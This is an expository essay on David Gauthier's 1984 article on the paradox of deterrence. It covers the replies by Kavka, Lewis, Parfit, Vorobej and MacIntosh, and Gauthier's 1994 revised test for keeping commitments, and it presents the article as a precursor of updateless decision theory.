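# Gauthier's "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) as a precursor of updateless decision theory

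## The paradox of deterrence and the standard view of rational choice

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an act by threatening to respond with harm. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), the philosopher David Gauthier considers threats that are worth making even though the person who makes them would only lose by carrying them out. He argues that if it is rational to make such a threat sincerely, it is also rational to carry it out when it fails. This contradicts the view that it is always rational to maximize one's own expected utility, which MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, calls "the central dogma" about instrumental rationality. Gauthier's article is of interest as a precursor of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, because that theory also tells agents to stand by the policy that looked best before they learned how things turned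 out.

The article came out of the nuclear debates of the early 1980s. Gauthier gave a preliminary version at a Maryland conference, "Nuclear Deterrence: Moral and Political Issues", and the conference papers appeared in Douglas MacLean's collection *The Security Gamble* (1984). The journal *Ethics* also printed the article in April 1984, and most later critics cite that printing. MacLean's collection includes replies by the philosophers David Lewis and Gregory Kavka and Gauthier's response, "Afterthoughts". Lewis worked from the conference draft, so a few sentences he quotes are missing from Gauthier's final version.

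### Two nations

Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, sets up the case with two nations, A and B. Both have nuclear arsenals, and both are rational in the sense that they maximize utility. B has some interest in attacking A. A hopes to prevent this and tells B that it will retaliate if B attacks. Their preferences are as follows:

- B would like to attack A, provided that A does not retaliate.
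- A wants above all that B not attack.
- If B does attack, A would rather not retaliate.

For the threat to have any force, B must also prefer leaving A alone to attacking and suffering retaliation.

A's reluctance to retaliate follows from ordinary aims. Davion (1995), in *Souci et connexion dans l'éthique de la politique générale*, reports Gauthier's own example of a nation that prefers no nuclear strikes to any and, failing that, wants as few as possible. Retaliating would add to the total. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, writes that a second strike would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout to wipe out the human race.

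The standard view of rational choice compares options by their expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes to the agent, each multiplied by its probability. Act-by-act maximization (known in Gauthier's literature as "straightforward maximization") means making this comparison afresh at every moment and choosing the act with the highest expected utility from then on. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) explains the appeal of this view before rejecting it. The appeal is that my acts cannot affect how my life has gone so far, so it seems that I should consider only how they would affect the rest of it. Causal decision theory (CDT) similarly holds that an agent should judge an act by what it would cause, given what she now knows.

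Apply this to A and the threat collapses:

1. Suppose B has attacked. Nothing A does now can cause the attack not to have happened. A can only choose between an attack with retaliation and an attack without it, and A prefers the latter. So A holds back.
2. B knows A's preferences and knows that A is rational, so B can work through step 1 in advance.
3. B therefore expects no retaliation, whatever A has announced.
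4. An attack without retaliation is what B wanted, so B attacks.

A could have avoided all this if B had believed the threat. B might well have believed it if A had formed a *deterrent intention*, which is a sincere conditional intention to retaliate, formed to prevent the attack.

Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. Let A value peace at 0, an attack without retaliation at −100, and an attack with retaliation at −150. Say the chance of attack is 40% if A has no intention to retaliate and 2% if A has one, and that A would act on the intention if it had it. Then:

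| | Intend to retaliate | Do not intend to |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility before any attack | 0.02 × (−150) = −3 | 0.4 × (−100) = −40 |
| Utility once B has attacked | −150 (A retaliates) | −100 (A holds back) |

Before any attack, having the intention is better by 37 points, but once an attack has happened, retaliating is worse by 50. More generally, if *q* is the chance of attack without the intention and *p* the chance with it, forming the intention is better whenever *p* times the loss from an attack with retaliation is smaller than *q* times the loss from an attack without it. (This ignores any harm from having the intention itself, such as a greater danger of accidental war.) Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) gives the same conditions in words: the attack must be likely enough to begin with, its harm great enough, and the drop in its probability large enough. Dworkin doubts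 that anyone can fill in the numbers for real weapons, and cites a State Department official who, after years of talk about calculated risk, had "never seen a calculation".

The top row of the table compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to each situation the agent might observe. A's better policy is "hold fire if B does not attack, retaliate if B does". The bottom row compares single acts in one of those situations, the one where B has attacked. A's preferences are the same in both rows, but the better policy includes retaliating, which is the worse act in the bottom row. Vorobej summarizes this by saying that it is rational for A to intend to act irrationally.

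Lee (1985), in *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, derives a contradiction from this. It is rational to threaten nuclear retaliation but would not be rational to carry it out. Yet in the circumstances of nuclear deterrence, it is not rational to threaten what it would not be rational to do, because the opponent can see that the threatener would have no reason to follow through. So the threat is both rational and not rational. Avoiding the contradiction requires giving up one of the claims that lead to it, and Gauthier gave up the claim that carrying out the threat would be irrational.

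### When the puzzle is real

Most threats raise no such problem. A parent who threatens to turn the car around may be bluffing, have a reputation to keep up, or want to go home. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, disagrees with Gauthier's conclusion but praises his care in separating the paradoxical cases from all the others. Four conditions mainly distinguish the paradoxical cases.

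The paradox assumes that B would detect a bluff. If A could fool B, A would get the benefit of the threat without intending to carry it out, and the standard view would recommend lying. Kavka admits that bluffing will usually be promising, but he describes defenders who cannot count on it: a poor liar, a group that must decide collectively, and anyone facing a shrewd opponent who knows them well. A government also has to worry about leaks and spies.

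**Retaliation is not automatic.** A might build a machine that launches the missiles whenever B attacks. This is a *precommitment*, a step taken in advance that removes a later choice or changes its payoffs. Dworkin points out that such a machine lowers the risk of retaliation by making the threat more credible, and so an attack less likely, but raises it by taking away A's chance to reconsider. A makes only one decision, whether to build the machine, and CDT can handle that decision easily. Vorobej notes that Gauthier's cases exclude outside mechanisms of this kind. Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour, who analysed deterrence with game theory, thought this exclusion was a mistake because, in their view, Gauthier's calculations make sense only if precommitments guarantee the retaliation.

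**No reputation is at stake.** If A will face other enemies later, retaliating now may persuade them that A means what it says. Retaliation then has good consequences, and an act-by-act maximizer would retaliate. To exclude such reputation effects, Gauthier's 1994 article uses a story adapted from Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is selling up and retiring to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both harvest alone. The story involves no threats, which suggests that the problem concerns sincere commitment in general and has little to do with weapons.

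**Retaliation serves no further end.** If a second strike would destroy B's remaining missiles or stop the war, A has an ordinary reason to launch it. Wanting revenge would also give A a reason, since A would then no longer prefer to hold back. (Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, mentions the view that a rational agent cannot have senseless, destructive revenge as an end, but that view requires more of rationality than efficiently pursuing whatever one wants.) Lewis adds that the puzzle disappears even if A foresees only that retaliation would *seem* useful when the time came.

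The deterrent intention must also be worth forming. If it is too dangerous or unlikely to work, or if something with fewer drawbacks would do, A should not form it, so there is no paradox to explain.

Kavka thought that few actual situations would meet all these conditions, although he noted that writers on strategy often insist that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really intends to retaliate. Lewis thought that American deterrence came nowhere near meeting them. He argued that after a large attack the Commander-in-Chief would not know what had been hit, what was left, or whether there was still a country to protect, and so could never know that a counterattack was pointless. He also argued that an intention to strike back only where it might do some good is frightening enough to deter anyone. This seems a strong argument for keeping the paradox out of defence policy. It does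 not affect the theoretical question, because we can stipulate that A knows retaliation would be useless, and a theory of rational choice ought to cover that case.

### Rationality and morality

Lewis also distinguishes two paradoxes with this structure. In the paradox of instrumental rationality, forming an intention may serve your ends even though fulfilling it would not. In the moral paradox, forming an intention may be good even though fulfilling it would be evil. Gauthier wrote about rationality, while Kavka and the philosopher Anthony Kenny wrote mostly about morality. Kenny argued that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. The two paradoxes coincide when your ends are good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them inefficiently, because the irrational choice is then also immoral.

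Kavka's 1978 paper set the terms for much of this discussion. His nation N is in much the same position as A, except that N's reasons against retaliating are moral ones. He calls N's predicament a Special Deterrent Situation and defines it by four conditions:

- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense.
- The intention would very likely work.
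- The harms on both sides are very large, and the threatened harm is roughly equal to the harm of the offense, or smaller.
- The defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

When Kavka revised the paper for *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he replaced the comparison of harms. He instead required that having the intention be substantially better on a utilitarian evaluation that takes probabilities into account. This brings his case closer to the calculation in the table above.

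He then adds the moral assumption that when a disaster involving grave injustice threatens, one should do whatever has the highest expected utility, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Three paradoxes follow.

It can be right to form an intention to do what one knows would be wrong. This contradicts the principle that intending to do wrong is itself wrong, which Kavka finds, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant and many others. Making the intention conditional does not excuse it, since someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is about as bad as a murderer even if no insult comes. But we normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, and a deterrent intention also has what Kavka calls "autonomous effects". It changes the opponent's behaviour whether or not the act ever takes place, and if it succeeds, the occasion for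 the act never arises.

Yet a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, even though forming it is the right thing to do and a bad person could do it. She could pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counts that only as trying to form the intention. A rational intention has to rest on the agent's view of the reasons for the act, and she sees conclusive reasons against retaliating.

A good agent may therefore have to corrupt herself, perhaps by entering a re-education programme in the hope of coming out preferring retribution to the lives of innocents. Strategists had already discussed handing control of the weapons to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful, and Kavka treats the defender's own future self as another candidate to control them. He answers the objection that bluffing would be easier by saying that she can bluff and try to change at the same time, and that even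 a slim chance of success is worth having when enough is at stake.

All three results depend on the moral assumption. A strict Kantian, for whom only character and will matter, can reject it, and a strict utilitarian can accept the paradoxes as true. Kavka thought both positions too one-sided to represent what most people believe.

Kavka's argument that a good agent cannot form the intention needs little change to apply to A. If we replace the conclusive moral reasons with conclusive reasons of self-interest, it follows that a rational A cannot sincerely intend to retaliate, however much A would gain from the intention, unless A first finds a way to become less rational or to want different things. Kavka took it to be beyond dispute that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive once B has attacked, but Gauthier disputed this premise.

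## Gauthier's argument that a rational threat is rational to carry out

Gauthier accepts Kavka's view that nobody can rationally intend to do what she takes to be irrational, but he reasons from the intention to the act rather than, like Kavka, from the act to the intention. He argues that because it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, retaliating must be rational too. Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, quotes Gauthier describing this as "moving from the rationality of intention to the rationality of action".

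The version below rests on the reconstruction in *Retaliation Rationalized*, where MacIntosh draws on both Gauthier's article and "Afterthoughts".

1. Forming an intention is something an agent does, and it is rational if it has a higher expected utility than not forming it.
2. In A's situation, forming the deterrent intention has the higher expected utility.
3. So it is rational for A to form it.
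4. If adopting an intention is rational, so is acting on it in the circumstances the agent foresaw.
5. A foresaw that B might attack anyway. B has now attacked, and nothing else has changed.
6. So it is rational for A to retaliate, even though holding back would now have the higher expected utility.

The first three steps apply the standard view to an intention instead of an act. Step 4 is the *intention-to-action principle*, which the argument needs to go beyond step 3.

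### When the intention is worth forming

Whether step 2 holds depends on the numbers. As an illustration, give peace a utility of 1, an attack with retaliation a utility of 0, and an attack without retaliation a utility of *u*, somewhere between the two. As before, *p* is the chance of attack with the intention and *q* the chance without it. Assume for now that A retaliates only if it has the intention, and always does so then. The expected utilities are:

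- Intending: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*
- Not intending: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × *u* = (1 − *q*) + *qu*

Intending is better when 1 − *p* is greater than (1 − *q*) + *qu*, which simplifies to *p* < *q*(1 − *u*).

Suppose the probability of attack is 0.5 without the intention (*q*) and 0.1 with it (*p*), and that an unanswered attack is worth 0.4. Intending then yields 0.9 and not intending yields 0.7. Intending is better whenever *p* is below 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the intention would be worth forming even if it deterred B much less effectively.

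Equivalently, the intention must cut the chance of attack by a proportion greater than *u*. In this example, the cut must be more than 40%, and it is 80%. *u* is also what A gives up by retaliating once B has attacked, since A then gets 0 instead of 0.4. So the more A would lose by carrying out the threat, the more effective the threat has to be.

A cannot choose to form the intention, benefit from the lower chance of attack, and then hold back if B attacks anyway, even though this plan would be better still, worth 0.94. Gauthier explained why in 1994, when writing about assurances. Someone can give a sincere assurance and later break it, but she cannot choose to do both, because choosing to give it sincerely means already intending to keep it. Likewise, if A plans to hold back, it does not have the deterrent intention, and if B can tell, the chance of attack returns to 0.5.

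Dworkin gives an everyday case in which you can benefit from forming an intention but not from acting on it. You own something that you would sell for $100 or more, and a buyer who would pay up to $150 offers you $110. Your best chance of getting $125 may be to commit to refusing anything less. If the buyer doesn't raise the offer, you would gain by changing your mind and taking the $110, but the commitment may still have been worth making. Dworkin thinks the same principles apply to nuclear weapons, though the higher stakes make it less likely that the expected gains will outweigh the possible losses.

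### From the intention to the act

MacIntosh calls step 4 the Inheritance Principle, because the act inherits its rationality from the intention. (He takes the name from Vorobej, who was following Derek Parfit.) Gauthier thought that calling the intention rational already amounts to calling the act rational. In the conference draft he wrote that someone who accepts deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". This states the principle more than it supports it, since an opponent can say that the intention and the act are different things.

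MacIntosh also finds a more substantial argument in Gauthier. The intention to retaliate is rational only if it would deter B, and it would deter B only if it would probably lead to retaliation. If A remains free, rational and well informed, it will retaliate only if retaliating is rational. So if the intention is rational, retaliating must be rational too.

MacIntosh at first considers this a bad argument, because Gauthier seems to infer that retaliating is rational from the fact that it would be useful to A if it were. But MacIntosh then suggests, on Gauthier's behalf, that although usefulness cannot make a belief true, it may help determine what is rational if "rational" is defined in terms of what best serves the agent's ends.

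Gauthier developed a similar thought in 1994. He argued that we can judge beliefs by whether they are true, however we arrived at them, but that single acts have no comparable standard. He therefore proposed to judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on how well the agent's life goes. These include the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance, as well as the acts it recommends. An act is then rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. This is a reason to evaluate acts indirectly, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that single acts do have their own standard, namely their consequences.

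Gauthier argues that A should not think again once B has attacked, because A has already taken this possibility into account. The one chance in ten of ending up with 0 is why the intention was worth 0.9 and not 1, and weighing it again would count it twice. Dworkin rejects step 4 but makes a related point about changing one's mind. A may reconsider because it decides that it should never have formed the intention, or because its beliefs and values have changed. But the threat's failure alone is no reason to recalculate, because failure was always possible.

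With the figures above, if A learns that the chance of attack was 0.35 all along, which is over the threshold, the intention was a poor bet and A has grounds for dropping it. If the chance was 0.1, A has just been unlucky. In practice the two cases would be hard to tell apart, since an attack is some evidence that A misjudged B.

An agent who acts on an old decision without reconsidering it might still seem irrational. According to MacIntosh, Gauthier replies that the agent is at worst acting in an irrational *manner*, meaning without further deliberation. If it was rational to adopt a policy of acting that way, it is rational to act on the policy.

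Kroon reads the 1984 article as also relying on the agent's integrity over time. The agent who retaliates is the same agent who formed the intention, and she has not changed since, so it would be strange to call her irrational merely for following through. Kroon thinks integrity instead counts against Gauthier. A rational agent rejects vicious and useless acts in every other context, so it is hard to see how she could form the intention and keep her integrity.

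### The limits of the claim

Gauthier thinks some threats are irrational. If *p* were 0.35, intending would yield 0.65 and not intending would yield 0.7, so A should not form the intention and the principle would not apply. Gauthier also did not say that American nuclear deterrence was a paradoxical case, though Lewis complains that he should have denied it.

He also does not think the earlier decision forces A to retaliate. MacIntosh stresses that Gauthier wants retaliation to be a free and voluntary choice that A makes after the attack, with full knowledge of the situation. In a 1994 article, Gauthier explains how an agent can be both rational and free in this sense. A rational person can do many things that her reasons count against, and her rationality consists in choosing on the basis of those reasons. So A could hold back, but Gauthier thinks that would be a mistake.

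A's preferences are also unchanged. It still values an unanswered attack at 0.4 and an attack with retaliation at 0. MacIntosh points out that Gauthier's agent wants only to minimize harm and has no desire to keep promises for their own sake. A new desire for revenge or for keeping its word could have removed the puzzle and made step 4 unnecessary.

Gauthier therefore still uses utility as the standard, but he applies it to the intention together with the acts it requires, and counts those acts as rational because they belong to the better option. In the example, A compares 0.9 with 0.7 before the attack, and Gauthier does not let the later comparison of 0 with 0.4 overturn the result. As MacIntosh puts it, rational agents must maximize on Gauthier's view, but they need not always make maximizing choices.

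### Constrained maximization

By his own account, Gauthier had been arguing since "Reason and Maximization" (1975) that an agent should not derive all her reasons for acting directly from her aim. The 1984 article applies this idea to threats. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he applied it to agreements and made it the basis of a theory of morality.

The central case in that book is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. From best to worst, the outcomes for each person are defecting while the other cooperates, both cooperating, both defecting, and cooperating while the other defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two act-by-act maximizers will therefore both defect, although each would do better if both cooperated.

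Gauthier's solution is to become a *constrained maximizer*, someone who cooperates with people she recognizes as having the same disposition, provided she can expect to benefit. She keeps her side of the arrangement even when she could gain by defecting, but she doesn't cooperate with people who would take advantage of her. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) quotes Gauthier's description of an agent who "chooses, on utility maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds".

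This is different from taking a long view of one's interests. Gauthier says a constrained maximizer may have to do her part even when she would have been better off never entering the cooperation. A is in this position after a failed threat.

When two constrained maximizers cooperate, they carry out their intentions and both do better than they would have by defecting. A, however, carries out its intention only if its threat has failed, and it then gets the worst outcome on its list. The 1984 article treats both kinds of commitment alike, but Gauthier later decided that this difference mattered.

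*Two Gauthiers?* also raises a problem about what the constraint is. If it is a mechanism that makes the agent cooperate whatever she prefers at the time, her cooperation does not seem voluntary. If it is a new preference for cooperating with people like herself, she is doing what she most prefers and nothing is constraining her. MacIntosh thinks these are the only two options and that Gauthier's text supports both. The same problem arises for the deterrent intention, and some critics thought that only a mechanism would make Gauthier's calculation work.

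### Does the threat need a precommitment?

Brams and Kilgour argue in *Optimal Deterrence* that the missing precommitment is a problem because a threat without credibility is empty and empty threats invite attack.

Gauthier's calculation does depend on credibility. The figure of 0.1 reflects what B expects A to do. If B expects A to decide against retaliating after an attack, A's intention to retaliate will do little to deter B, and *p* will rise towards *q*.

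But A's response does not have to be certain. Let *r* be the chance that A would follow through. A's expected utility if attacked is then (1 − *r*)*u*, and intending is better when *p* < *q*(1 − *u*) / (1 − (1 − *r*)*u*). If *r* is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.33, slightly higher than before because A sometimes avoids the harm of retaliating. B would presumably fear an 80% chance of retaliation less than certain retaliation, so *p* would rise too. As long as *p* stayed below 0.33, A should still form the intention.

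It is also unclear why the credibility has to come from a precommitment. A free and rational A would need one if it would otherwise hold back after an attack, but Gauthier denies that it would hold back. If he is right, B can predict that A will retaliate just from knowing that A is rational and intends to retaliate if attacked. So the complaint assumes the standard view of rational action and gives no independent reason to reject Gauthier's.

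B will expect a free and rational A to retaliate only if B thinks that A accepts step 4, so the low value of *p* in step 2 already depends on A's accepting the principle. Gauthier therefore cannot simply cite the calculation as evidence that the principle is true. A machine that launched the missiles automatically could produce the same figures of 0.9 and 0.7, but those figures would not show that a free agent would be rational to launch the missiles herself.

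Gauthier's best answer comes from his 1994 discussion of Kavka's "toxin puzzle". In the puzzle, a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink.

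Gauthier imagines that you could instead spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. If the scholar would accept this as proof of your intention, and you had no better method, it would surely be worth doing for a million dollars. Deciding to drink the toxin would be better still, since you would get the same money without the unpleasant night. Gauthier concludes that a rational person would decide to drink the toxin and then drink it.

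This is a good reason to *want* to be able to commit oneself by a decision alone, but it doesn't show that a rational person can do so. Gauthier recognizes that an objector can agree that making up your mind would be best, if you could do it, and still insist that drinking the toxin would be irrational. He replies that such an objector has to treat rationality as an obstacle the agent must outwit, and he takes this to count against the objector's view.

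Dworkin thinks it is partly an empirical question whether people need outside help to keep their commitments. One person may need only a good argument to carry out a threat, while another may need side bets or institutional arrangements. So Brams and Kilgour could be right that actual governments need precommitments, even if Gauthier is right about what it would be rational for an agent to do without one.

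## Objections from other philosophers and Gauthier's 1994 revision

Lewis accepts the first three steps of Gauthier's argument, so he agrees that A should form the deterrent intention if it is the best way to prevent the attack. He rejects step 4, the intention-to-action principle. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* he says that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two acts, and that we should judge each on its own merits. On his view, in a paradoxical case it is rational to form the intention but not to retaliate.

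Gauthier had anticipated this objection. He claimed first that the objector's position was no different from his own, and then that it was inconsistent. Lewis replies, "My opposed judgments are consistent because I make them about different things." He accepts Gauthier's definition of an irrational act as one that the agent should not perform. He thinks that A should form the intention and should not retaliate, although, sadly, forming the intention might cause A to retaliate.

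Lewis is right that the two judgments are consistent, since they conflict only for someone who already accepts step 4. But he denies that premise without showing it to be false, so he has shown only that Gauthier needs a better argument for it.

### Judging the intention and the act separately

Lewis suggests one such argument in a footnote. An intention seems to be a compound of belief and desire about your own future acts, so you cannot implant one in yourself just by saying "I shall." You would have to implant a desire that would move you to retaliate. Retaliating would then satisfy one of your desires, so it seems instrumentally rational after all. Lewis answers that this is rational only in a minimal sense. If the new desire does not fit with your other desires, acting on it does not serve your desires as a whole.

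Kavka holds the moral version of Lewis's view, but they differ about the agent. Lewis says that someone who forms the intention to retaliate does right in forming it and would do wrong in carrying it out, and he sees no need for a single verdict on her. Kavka thinks, in MacIntosh's summary, that she is less than fully rational whatever she does. If she doesn't form the intention, she irrationally allows the harms of an attack. If she forms it and retaliates, she acts irrationally. If she forms it and holds back, she fails to act on an intention that it was rational to have.

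Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, offers a counterexample to the view that an act is rational if it was rational to enter the state that produces it. In what he calls Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realizes that threats are now useless, and will soon leave. Meanwhile, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, so that view implies that beating the children and burning the manuscripts were rational too, even though they did no good.

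Gauthier accepted that the crazy acts in this case were rational, partly because they would help to convince the robber. Parfit therefore stipulates that seeing the drug taken is enough to convince the robber. The example is hard to answer if the principle covers every advantageous disposition. It is less decisive against a principle about intentions, since Gauthier's retaliator is sane and acts on a decision she made for reasons.

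Parfit also defends Lewis against the charge of inconsistency. He argues that a deterrent policy strictly requires only the intention to retaliate, because nobody retaliates if the policy succeeds. Any retaliation is an unwelcome side effect, and we often accept a policy without approving of its bad side effects.

Gauthier also cannot infer that retaliating is rational from the fact that A would benefit from believing so. He imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and conceded that these beliefs could be false. Parfit adds that the demon might reward the belief that rational acts require being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. The reward would give people a reason to try to acquire the belief, but no evidence that it was true.

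### Applying Gauthier's standard after the attack

Vorobej's 1986 critique is more damaging because he grants step 4. As MacIntosh sets it out, Vorobej agrees that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition for the agent to have, but he asks which disposition is best once B has attacked. A retaliatory disposition can no longer deter B and can only cause more harm. In the earlier example, keeping it is now worth 0 and dropping it is worth 0.4, so by Gauthier's own standard A should drop it and not retaliate.

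Vorobej then uses step 4 in reverse. If it is rational to act on any rational intention, and retaliating is irrational, then the intention to retaliate was never rational.

MacIntosh rejects Gauthier's charge that recalculating would count the same outcome twice. When A formed the intention, it might have led either to peace or to retaliation. After the attack it can lead only to retaliation, so A faces a new choice with different prospects. Gauthier can also say that it is best to be the *kind of agent* who stands by her earlier intentions, since otherwise they would not deter anyone. But MacIntosh replies that, once the attack has happened, the best kind of agent to be is one who reconsiders.

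This objection defeats the 1984 inference as it stands, since nothing in the six steps explains why A should apply the standard only before the attack. Gauthier could add that restriction, but he would need a reason for it. In 1984 he wrote that a deterrer's "reason for sticking to her guns" was that the expected utility of her failed policy had depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit replies that this may be true of her expectations before the attack, but asks why she should remain faithful to the policy once the attack has happened.

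A could avoid the question by making its disposition impossible to revoke, which MacIntosh compares to a doomsday machine inside a person's head. But Gauthier wanted retaliation to be a free choice made after the attack, and an agent with an irrevocable disposition would have made her choice before it. Similarly, suppose I put a slow-acting poison in your soup and regret it once you have drunk it, but there is no antidote. I killed you freely, but I made that choice before you drank.

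### Whether a rational agent can form the intention

Lewis assumes that A can form the intention while believing that retaliation would be irrational. A separate objection is that no rational agent could do this. Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) illustrates the difficulty without enemies or threats. You get a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin later, whether or not you then drink it. Drinking it can therefore only make you ill. You can foresee this at midnight, so it seems that you cannot sincerely intend to drink, however much you want the money.

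This supports Gauthier against Lewis. If an agent cannot rationally intend an act she expects to be irrational, then the rationality of the intention and that of the act cannot be assessed entirely separately, at least when she forms the intention simply by making up her mind. Gauthier needs some connection of this kind for step 4.

But the puzzle is also a problem for steps 2 and 3, which assume A can adopt the intention because of its benefits. If a rational A cannot adopt it, its high expected utility is irrelevant.

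The objection, however, assumes that drinking the toxin or retaliating is irrational, which Gauthier denies. If drinking is rational, a rational person can intend to drink. Gauthier and Kavka disagree about whether we should evaluate the intention or the act first, and the connection between the two does not settle that question.

Kroon denies any such connection. He thinks a rational agent can form the deterrent intention by vividly imagining the attack. She becomes angry, finds that in this state she would want revenge more than to do what is best, and decides on that basis what she would do. She knows that retaliating would still be irrational. But she and her opponent both know that she might not stay rational after most of her world is destroyed.

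Kroon admits that imagined anger can be a poor guide to real behaviour, as when people feel brave while watching a violent film. He also says that a truly rational agent will not retaliate if the attack comes. Her intention is therefore credible only to the extent that she and her opponent expect her rationality to fail. This may well describe human beings, but it does not support Gauthier's claim that retaliating would be rational.

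### Gauthier's new test

By 1994 Gauthier had given up the 1984 argument. In *Assure and Threaten*, he still rejects act-by-act maximization and still thinks that the farmer who is retiring to Florida should return his neighbour's help. In one version of the story, the farmer gets 10 if he receives help and does not return it, 8 if they help each other, and 5 if each harvests alone. A farmer who would always take the 10 cannot sincerely promise to return the help, so he gets 5.

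The difficulty is to say which commitments a rational person should keep. Gauthier calls an act *intentionally compatible* with your earlier acts if you could have performed each of them while intending to do this one later. Breaking a promise is not intentionally compatible with having made it sincerely. He considers three rules:

1. Always choose an act that is compatible with everything you did before. This is too strict. If you thoughtlessly promise to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for a very important interview, you would have to keep the promise.
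2. Choose an act that is compatible with your earlier *rational* acts. This is too lax. Suppose you offer $100 for something when you should have known that the owner would take $50. Your offer was not rational, so once you had the object you could refuse to pay. Nobody who knew this about you would deal with you.
3. Compare how your life will go if you keep the commitment with how you would expect it to have gone if you had made no such commitment at all. If keeping it is at least as good, choose the best act that is compatible with it. If keeping it is worse, do whatever is best from now on.

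The third rule is Gauthier's new test. Under this rule, you should pay the $100 if the object is worth that much to you, and you should miss the meeting. The farmer should return the help, since 8 is better than 5, even though he could now get 10 by not returning it.

Gauthier reaches a different conclusion about threats. He imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One lives further along it and announces that he will stop contributing, because his neighbour will have to maintain the lane anyway. She threatens to stop maintaining it too. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she is left with a neglected lane. She would prefer to maintain the lane by herself, as she would have done if she had never made the threat.

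| Commitment | Keep it | Break it | Never make it | Rational to keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the neighbour's help | 8 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Drink the toxin | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million | No money, no illness | Yes |
| Neglect the lane | Neglected lane | Maintain it alone | Maintain it alone | No |
| Retaliate after an attack | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4, or 1 if B would not have attacked | No |

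The figures in the last row are from the earlier nuclear example. The farmer and the toxin drinker have already received the benefits they committed themselves to get, but someone who has to carry out a threat has received nothing for making it, because the threat has failed.

Gauthier changed his mind because of what the agent learns from this failure. In 1984 he thought that the failure alone gave A no reason to recalculate. He now says that A has learned something important, because it believed that threatening was its best course of action and this turned out to be false. Retaliating would disregard that knowledge.

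This is less of a discovery than it sounds, because A always knew that the threat might fail. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, notes that an agent who follows the 1984 theory asks whether her commitment really did improve the odds, while one who follows the 1994 theory asks whether she is still better off for having made it. Gauthier's general aim, that one's life go as well as possible, could support either question. The new test protects A from having to carry out a disastrous threat, but it also prevents A from making the threat. In the earlier example, A's expected utility is therefore 0.7, whereas the intention would have given it 0.9.

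### Lesser threats and threat policies

The new test allows some threats. Gauthier says that individual threats are "normally foolish", because carrying one out normally leaves the agent worse off than if she had never made it. But if an agent adopts a general policy of making threats and carrying them out, she should compare her situation with what it would have been without the *policy*.

He gives the example of a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the policy has saved the firm $10 million by discouraging price cuts, and that retaliating against one competitor that cuts them anyway would cost $3 million. The firm would do better not to retaliate this time. But even if it retaliates, it will be $7 million better off than it would have been without the policy, so on Gauthier's test it is rational to retaliate.

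An apocalyptic threat cannot be part of such a policy. If it failed, the agent would lose more by carrying it out than she had gained, or could still expect to gain, from the whole policy. She would not carry it out, and since she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier concludes, "Rational deterrence is limited in ways that I have previously failed to recognize." He also suggests that policies of threatening may make sense only when some of the other people involved are not fully rational, because the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting threats.

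The test also rules out some useful promises. In another version of the harvest story, there is a 20% chance that the retiring farmer will end up with 0 if he returns his neighbour's help. Promising to return it is still worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, against 5 for harvesting alone. The neighbour expects 10 from an unconditional promise, 9 from harvesting alone, and only 8 if the farmer will return the help only when he is lucky. So she will help only in return for an unconditional promise. But if the farmer were unlucky, keeping that promise would leave him with less than the 5 he would have had by harvesting alone, so on the new test he would break it. He therefore cannot sincerely make the promise, and both are worse off as a result.

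Gauthier says that embedding a promise in a general policy can make greater risks acceptable, but he admits that this does not fully solve the problem. He had objected that the standard view could prevent rational people from making commitments that would benefit them, and his own theory sometimes has the same effect. He concludes that no account of rationality can guarantee that an agent's choices will look best from every point in her life.

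Parfit raises a different problem for a closely related principle that Gauthier had defended in reply to him. Two men live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. The first keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the second his slave. The second protects his freedom by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

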